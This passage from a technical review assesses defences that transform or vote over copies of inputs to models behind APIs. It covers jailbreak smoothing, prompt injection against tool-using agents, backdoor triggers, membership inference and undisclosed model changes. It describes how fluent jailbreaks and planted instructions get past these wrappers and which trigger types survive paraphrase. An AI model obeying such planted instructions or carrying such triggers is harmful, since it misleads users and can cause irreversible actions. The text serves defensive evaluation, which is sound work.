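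The network avoids most of this loss by choosing summaries and reformatting for prompts that look like attacks, and spelling correction or a change of tense for ordinary ones. But that makes it partly an attack detector, so an attack that looks ordinary would get the mild changes, which do little against semantic attacks. Ji and colleagues trained the network on prompts from two of the three attack programs they tested, so its results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar attacks.

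### Breaking the prompt, then repairing it

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its wrapper randomly changes characters or words in each copy of the prompt, then has a language model turn the damaged text back into normal prose, using the seven operations from semantic smoothing. This repair step has the same role as the denoiser in front of an image classifier. If most copies get an answer, the wrapper returns the model's answer to the original prompt; otherwise, it returns one of the refusals.

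The guarantee in the title comes from a general inequality about averages. The vote succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

For ten copies and ε = 0.05, the theorem's bound requires a single copy to defeat the attack with probability 0.89. Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact voting formula requires only about 0.70. More importantly, the theorem assumes that single copies usually defeat the attack, and whether they do is the main question for a semantic attack.

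The tests included GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers could reach only through its API. In the table, AutoDAN-Turbo is another program that writes fluent jailbreaks. The last column shows accuracy on honest instructions, and all figures are percentages.

| Defence | PAIR | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN-Turbo | Honest instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | | 64 | 63.2 |
| SmoothLLM | 34 | 40 | 56 | 44.0 |
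| Semantic smoothing, chosen operations | 24 | 22 | 38 | 58.7 |
| Disrupt and rectify, chosen operations | 12 | 16 | 31 | 61.2 |

Disrupt-and-rectify smoothing has the best figures in every column and little downside for honest users. It still lets through nearly a third of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks, even though nobody had adapted those attacks to this defence.

The adaptive test is also weak. Lin and colleagues used only PAIR, because the wrapper has no gradient for other attacks to follow. Adapting the attack raised its success by four points against disrupt-and-rectify smoothing and lowered it by two against semantic smoothing. The attack gained so little from adapting that it probably made poor use of what it could learn about the defence, so these figures are better read as a lower limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

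The extra calls take time. In a test on machine-optimised suffixes, an answer took 0.7 seconds without the defence, 1.6 seconds with two copies and 7.7 seconds with ten.

### An audit with jailbreaks from the internet

Many real jailbreaks are texts that people write and share, although attack programs are convenient for experiments. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 such prompts, mostly from public forums, code repositories and datasets, and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. In their tests, SmoothLLM used ten copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters replaced, and semantic smoothing used seven rewordings.

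| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% | 1.5% |
| Gemma 4, OLMo 3.1, Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean of all six | 13.33% | 15.17% | 16.00% |

Neither wrapper lowered the attacks' average success rate, as Pratap and colleagues had predicted before looking at the results. Changing a few letters doesn't alter the meaning of a role-play scenario, so the k-instability assumption fails. Rewording the scenario without changing its meaning also leaves the attack intact.

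Only two of the six models could show a benefit from a defence, which is not apparent from the means across all six. The other four refused every prompt without a defence, so no wrapper could improve them. On the two that could benefit, mean attack success was 40% undefended, 43.5% with SmoothLLM and 47.25% with semantic smoothing.

The evidence that the wrappers do harm is weaker than the evidence that they don't help. Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM has a p-value of about 0.03, but it is the largest increase in 30 model-defence comparisons. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and the simplest correction would require a p-value below 0.0017. Across all six models, 91 of 600 attacks succeeded with SmoothLLM and 80 succeeded without a defence. Chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time.

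If Phi-4's increase is real, one cause may be that random characters disturb the surface features that the model's refusals depend on, as Pratap and colleagues suggest. The vote could also contribute, since a prompt that succeeds on 70% of independent copies succeeds on a majority of ten about 85% of the time.

The judge is another possible explanation. It was the language model Llama Guard 3, and people checked only some of its labels. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts sometimes make a model reply that the question is meaningless, and that some judges count this reply as a jailbreak. The judge in the audit had instructions to look for meaningful compliance, which should make that mistake rarer.

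The models ran on a local workstation, whereas the supplier of a commercial API may also screen prompts and responses. Such screening could change both the undefended success rate and how much a wrapper changes it. However, the prompts were copied from a forum and not tuned to defeat the wrappers, so a wrapper that doesn't help against them is unlikely to do better against an attacker who knows how it works.

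The audit tested self-denoised smoothing, a close relative of disrupt-and-rectify smoothing, which the audit did not test. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the words or word pieces in each of seven copies of the prompt, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over the copies. The attack success rate on Granite fell from 56% to 28%, a difference that remained significant after correction for 30 comparisons. On Phi-4 it rose from 24% to 36%, which may be chance. Pratap and colleagues argue that a model asked to restore fluent text will tend to rebuild the attack from what remains. The Granite result suggests that models sometimes fail to do this, so breaking and repairing a prompt may help some weak models, though each model would have to be tested to find out which.

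### Instructions planted in documents and web pages

In indirect prompt injection, the attack is in the material that the model reads for the user, such as a review containing an instruction to call a product useless. The wrapper can alter only this untrusted text and leave the user's request alone, but a faithful rewording keeps the instruction. The rewriter is usually a language model too, so it may follow the instruction while rewording it.

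*SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured paraphrasing and voting separately on Llama 3.1 8B. The voting wrapper sampled several answers to the same unaltered prompt. In the table, attack success is the model's score on the attacker's task, and the other two columns give its score on the user's task. All figures are percentages.

| User's task | Defence | Attack success | User's task, attacked | User's task, no attack |
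|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | none | 64 | 9 | 79 |
| News topics | paraphrase | 37 | 20 | 22 |
| News topics | vote | 35 | 22 | 81 |
| Reading questions | none | 85 | 6 | 68 |
| Reading questions | paraphrase | 3 | 29 | 35 |
| Reading questions | vote | 44 | 23 | 71 |

Paraphrasing nearly eliminated the attack on reading questions, but it also halved the score on unattacked documents. On news topics, accuracy without an attack fell to 22%, slightly worse than guessing among the four topics. Paraphrasing reduced news accuracy far less in the earlier tests on honest inputs, so something specific to this setup, such as a lost instruction or answer format, probably explains part of the drop. Some of the apparent protection arises because the model was no longer doing any task well.

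Voting kept the model useful on clean documents but left attack success between 34% and 45% on all six tasks in the study. Liu and colleagues explain that a planted instruction pushes every sample towards the same wrong response. Neither defence in the table is a vote over paraphrases, which might do somewhat better, but most paraphrases would still preserve the planted instruction.

Attackers can also prepare for paraphrasing. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the user's question gave little protection once the attacker adapted. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) includes paraphrasing among the defences that adaptive attacks broke.

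Liu and colleagues' own method, SecInfer, also generates several responses, but it leaves the document unchanged and varies the general instructions that tell the model how to reason. It then picks the response that best fits the user's request, so one good response out of five can be enough. If the task has a fixed list of answers, SecInfer discards responses that aren't on the list and takes a vote among the rest. For free text, it groups similar responses and has a judge model choose between the groups.

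The defence kept attack success at or near zero on all four models, including the closed models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Attack success stayed at or below 6% under six adaptive attacks. However, the strongest of these attacks stopped the model from completing the user's task almost every time, so an attacker could still make the product useless.

The selection rule depends on the planted task looking different from the user's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it fails when both tasks have the same list of possible answers. For example, if a shop uses a model to sort reviews into positive and negative, and a planted instruction tells the model to answer "positive", that answer is on the list, so the wrapper cannot rule it out.

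### When the model can act

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by sending emails or running commands. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the files and program output that agents encountered while doing realistic computing tasks. The agents ran real commands inside isolated test machines. Without added defences, the attack succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average across 19 models, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%.

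A wrapper for an agent cannot safely run the whole agent once per copy and vote at the end. A classifier's bad answer on one copy does no harm if the other copies outvote it, but a vote cannot restore a file that an agent has deleted or take back a password it has sent. Even without an attack, an agent told to pay an invoice could pay it five times if it is run on five copies.

Running every copy also gives the attacker more chances. If each of five runs independently follows a planted instruction with probability 0.196, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.804⁵, or 66%. If the runs always behave alike, it stays at 19.6%. Real runs would fall somewhere in between, so acting on every copy can only increase the risk.

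The safer design is to have each copy propose an action, choose one proposal by majority vote, and run it once. Under the same assumption of independence, at least three of five proposals would follow the planted instruction 5.5% of the time. The real figure would be higher because the copies all read the same planted text. If the model usually obeys such text, the vote would raise the risk.

Counting proposals is harder than counting labels because several different commands can be reasonable next steps. Three unaffected copies might each produce a different command, while two compromised copies both repeat the attacker's command word for word. If the wrapper picks the most common proposal, the attacker wins with two of the five votes. The wrapper can require an absolute majority before it runs anything, but it will then often stop when nothing is wrong.

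SecInfer instead chooses among proposed actions by how well they fit the user's task, and it generated five candidates at each step. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks, the attack success rate fell from 21% to 2%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack went from 40% to 39%. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, the success rate of the stronger attacks fell from 61% to 1% for harmful actions and from 68% to 2% for data theft.

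Those tests did not use attacks designed to mislead the selection step in an agent. An action can also fit the user's task and still serve the attacker, as when an agent pays the right supplier using a changed account number. A developer can limit that damage by requiring a person's approval for payments and other actions that can't be undone, whichever proposal the agent selects.

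## Faults that every transformed copy shares

A paraphrase that keeps a planted instruction also keeps most other features of the text, and the same task model reads every version. The model can therefore make the same mistake on every copy, even without an attacker. If all five copies produce the same wrong answer, the unanimous vote looks like strong evidence that the answer is right. The wrapper can also do little about problems outside the input, which come from how the model was trained or what the provider does with it.

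### Facts the model does not know

If a model has learned the wrong founding date for a company, rewording the question won't supply the right one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewording rescues a missed question. The researchers had a language model paraphrase questions from four benchmarks, discarded paraphrases that failed either of two automatic checks for changes of meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.1, in per cent.

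| Benchmark | Right on original wording | Right by majority vote | Misses that no paraphrase rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3 | 38.4 | 79.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3 | 75.1 | 55.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0 | 93.6 | 51.7 |

In four out of five cases where the model missed a factual question, it also missed every reworded version. Misses include questions the model declined to answer, but on a subset of SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 declined only 11% of the questions and answered 50% incorrectly.

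Faghih and colleagues took the vote over grades (right, wrong or not attempted) instead of over answers. This lumps different wrong answers together, so a vote over answers might do somewhat better, as it did in the tests by Kozodoi and colleagues. But no vote can select an answer that none of the copies produced. Adding a document that contains the fact to the prompt would help more, and an API customer can do that.

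### Agreement as a sign of correctness

If the wrapper acts without human review whenever all the copies agree, it may act on an error they share. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* separates arbitrary errors, which change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, from consistent errors that a model learned from bad data. Disagreement between copies exposes only the arbitrary errors.

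Researchers usually score such warning signs by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer is rated more trustworthy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. *Just rephrase it!* (Yang, Chen and Pitas, 2024) used agreement across ten rewordings as a confidence score for small models from 2023. When the rewordings substituted synonyms in hard school science questions, this score reached an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.74 for a score based on the model's internal outputs. The rewordings also cut accuracy from 74.2% to 61.9%, so they were better at flagging doubtful answers than at improving them.

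In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's single most likely answer. A score based on agreement separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but the AUROC was only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors.

That failure is partly due to selection, since the researchers chose those errors for their perfect agreement. The frequency of such errors matters more. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between repeated queries, but about as many self-consistent ones. As models of this kind improve, agreement can therefore reveal a smaller share of the remaining errors. Tan and colleagues repeated the same wording each time, so paraphrases would probably make some of these wrong answers vary.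 Misconceptions are a particular problem. On TruthfulQA, which tests for them, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured an AUROC of only 0.58 for a similar score.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, made six mildly altered copies of each image, using changes such as a two-degree rotation, slight blur and JPEG compression. Over 16 combinations of network and dataset, the share of copies that kept the original label had an AUROC of 0.70. The model's top probability on the unaltered image had an AUROC of 0.88 and required one query instead of seven.

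A copy's label changes only if the alteration shifts the model's scores enough to close the gap between its top two classes. Alterations shifted the scores about equally for right and wrong answers, so whether a label changed depended mostly on that gap, which is already visible in the original scores. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, label agreement was no better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones.

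A customer who receives probabilities should therefore use them in preference to counting agreeing labels. Averaging the probabilities over copies may help a little more. The averaged confidence scored 0.94 on one group of networks, against 0.92 for the original confidence, but the two tied on another group. For a customer who receives only labels, counting agreement is better than nothing, with a score of 0.70.

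Noisy photographs were an exception. The networks were far too confident on them, and a score combining label agreement with changes in confidence outperformed the gap between the top two classes by 0.05 to 0.11.

### Misleading cues and skewed classes

If most of the cows in an image model's training data stand on grass, the model may label a brown dog in a meadow "cow". Mirroring, brightening and most crops leave the grass in place, so the vote across the transformed copies is still "cow". Random changes during training don't necessarily prevent this kind of mistake. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that networks learned a misleading pattern from very few examples among 50,000 or more, even when training shifted the pattern at random.

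Text moderation models can rely on similar cues. A model may wrongly associate a dialect with abuse, and swapping a few words for synonyms leaves the dialect intact. Rewriting the message in another style might remove it, but the developer has to suspect the cue to choose that augmentation. The developer can test a suspected cue by changing only that cue, for example by pasting the same dog onto sand or writing the same harmless message in two dialects. If the label changes, the model is relying on the cue.

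A model can also make stable mistakes because some classes were rare in its training data. In one of Kalita and Singh's tests, a network was right on 63% of retinal scans but kept its label on 91% of the altered copies. The 91% is slightly inflated because the rotation had no effect on these tiny images. Only 8% of the training scans showed drusen (deposits under the retina), compared with 25% of the test scans. The network recognised 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as its other answers.

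Every copy has the same bias towards common classes, so averaging can't remove it. A simple correction can remove some of it. The wrapper multiplies each class's probability by that class's share of the new data, divides by its share of the training data, and picks the largest result. Normal scans made up 47.2% of the training data and 25% of the test data. If the model gives a scan 0.60 for normal and 0.20 for drusen, the corrected scores are

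0.60 × 0.25/0.472 = 0.32 and 0.20 × 0.25/0.080 = 0.63

so drusen overtakes normal. Averaged over the retinal networks, this correction raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. It needs a probability for every class and the class shares in the training data, which a supplier may not disclose.

### A second model or a reversed question

Since the copies all go to the same model, a developer might query a different one. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors of a larger Llama model. That figure includes only cases where the second model repeated the same error every time, and other studies found much more overlap.

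In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Multiple choice gives models few ways to be wrong, so these figures probably overstate the overlap for free-text answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, which are the ones a customer would want to combine.

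Choosing a model from another family may not help much. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open models judge whether claims were true. With one method of reading the models' internal signals, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they didn't. With another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

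A customer could also use the API to run a check that needs no labels. The wrapper asks about a claim and its opposite in separate queries, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Paraphrases can't produce this kind of contradiction, because they all have the same correct answer.

Checking for contradictions catches only some errors. A model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one is consistent, so its answers alone don't show that it is wrong. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their text answers.

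### Triggers planted during training

Someone who can tamper with a model's training can plant a backdoor, which makes the model give a chosen output whenever a trigger appears in the input. The trigger might be a small coloured square on a photograph or a rare word in a review. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so testing it on ordinary labelled inputs won't reveal the backdoor.

A vote helps only if the augmentation destroys the trigger in most of the copies. Suppose the copies are five tight crops, one of the centre and one of each corner. If the trigger is a square in one corner, four of the crops leave it out, and the vote goes four to one against it. If the square is in the middle, all five crops may contain it.

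| Trigger | Change likely to remove it | Change likely to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch in a corner | tight crop of another area | slight change of brightness |
| Rare, meaningless word | paraphrase | spelling correction elsewhere in the text |
| Brand name | replacing all names | faithful paraphrase |
| Writing style | rewriting in another style | swapping a few synonyms |
| Topic or opinion | none that keeps the meaning | any faithful paraphrase |

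For the last kind of trigger, the rule that copies must preserve the meaning guarantees that the trigger survives.

Images also present a dilemma, because stronger blurring or shrinking is more likely to disable a trigger but also more likely to ruin the content (*Mask and Restore*, 2023). Zero-shot image purification tries to avoid this by blurring the image and then restoring the detail with a diffusion model, without access to the task model. *BadToken* (2025) tested it on a backdoored version of LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The purified images looked faithful to the originals, but the restoration largely brought back the trigger, especially when it was a patch, and the defence failed. *Lite-BD* (2026) replaces the diffusion model with a cheaper upscaling network. *SemPurify* (2026) notes that some earlier defences struggle with triggers spread over the whole image.

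In *SoK* (2024), JPEG compression cut the success rate of an attack on LLaVA to 0%, whether the pattern covered the image's border, its corners or all of it. This is weak evidence about triggers planted in training, because the attack instead tunes a pattern against a finished model, and such patterns often depend on exact pixel values. An attacker who controls the training can also adapt to the defence by including cropped, compressed or reworded triggers in the training data. Networks can learn misleading patterns that change position, so they would probably learn these triggers too.

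A well-known defence called STRIP blends the incoming image with several unrelated pictures, queries the model on each blend, and flags the image as suspicious if the labels agree. Blends of an ordinary image should get varying labels, while a strong trigger keeps producing the same one. This can detect triggers that work on any image and survive the blending, but it may miss triggers that work only on certain images.

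PatchCleanser, the masking defence from Xiang and colleagues, can also protect against a patch that triggers a backdoor. Its proof doesn't depend on why the patch fools the model, so the guarantee also applies to a backdoored model under the same conditions.

### Copying the model and identifying its training data

Improving a model's answers doesn't stop someone from copying the model by training another one on those answers. A wrapper may even help the copier by providing steadier and slightly more accurate training labels, though this is inferred from how wrappers work and not measured. Limiting each user's queries is a more direct defence, but it doesn't affect anyone who copies the task model from their own account.

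In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in the training data. Models tend to be more confident on examples they have seen. If training also included altered versions of each example, the attacker can learn more by querying several altered copies of the record. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) used the model's losses on such copies and identified membership more than 70% of the time, against a network with over 95% accuracy on new images.

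*Membership-Doctor* (2022) found that querying ten transformed copies improved the attack only slightly. Training with random augmentation protected the data much more than the extra queries exposed it, but only whoever trains the model can provide that protection. On one set of photographs, an attack was 97.5% accurate against a network trained without augmentation, but 71.0% accurate against one trained with random augmentation, even when the attacker used the copies.

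It is less clear whether a wrapper that combines copies would help or hinder this attack. The closest evidence comes from *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021), which combined several separately trained networks. On most datasets, combining them made confidence-based attacks more effective, but it often weakened an attack that altered each record 50 times and counted label changes. The effects may differ for a wrapper, which uses one network. Returning only labels would block the confidence-based attacks on the wrapper but not the counting attack.

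### Changes to the model behind the API

A developer's thresholds, learned weights and measured gains apply to the model that produced them. If the provider replaces that model, every transformed copy goes to the new one, and the developer can't tell from the vote that the model has changed.

Some changes affect only part of the traffic. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's responses in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Suppose a fault hits each of five copies independently at that rate. At least one copy is then affected 58% of the time, but a majority only 3% of the time. The vote would protect users from most of the damage, but it would hide the fault from a developer who logs only the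 combined answers. It would give no protection if the provider sent all five copies to the same faulty server.

Providers may also substitute a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise test queries and send those to the advertised model. Honest changes, such as a new default setting, also make substitution harder to detect because they can alter the answers without any change of model. *API-TAIL* (2026) distinguishes the two by looking at individual responses, because changed settings tend to shift a whole batch, while a partial substitution adds single responses that would be unusual for the advertised model. For models with public weights, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether the provider is serving the model it claims.

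Chauvin and colleagues devised a cheap check that needs only the text of the answers. It relies on prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can break the tie:

1. The customer sends many very short prompts three times each, with randomness set to its minimum, and keeps those that produce different first tokens.
2. The customer sends five of these prompts 50 times each and records how often each token appears.
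3. At regular intervals, the customer sends each prompt three more times and compares the new tokens with the record.

Over 23 days, the researchers found lasting changes at 8 of 53 commercial endpoints (each a model served by a particular provider). One provider's public changelog confirmed that it had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter one. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year. All 53 endpoints were cheap and had suitable prompts, so the rate of change may differ elsewhere.

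The check failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token wasn't visible. The standard version isn't available on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which don't let callers lower the randomness. The check also reacts to very small changes, so it can't show whether a change matters to the wrapper.

A developer can look for changes in the model's behaviour by storing a few hundred ordinary inputs, with the model's answer on every transformed copy, and sending the same copies again each week. Sending them several times on the first day shows how much the answers normally vary. If the variation later rises clearly above that level, that is a reason to measure again, on labelled inputs, how often the augmentation corrects wrong answers and how often it turns right answers wrong. Mixing the stored inputs into normal traffic makes them harder for a provider to single out.

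Tracking only the wrapper's accuracy gain is an unreliable way to detect problems. In the earlier example of 400 customer messages, the gain was 3.25 points with a standard error of about 1.8, so the gain could disappear entirely without the loss showing clearly in a weekly test.
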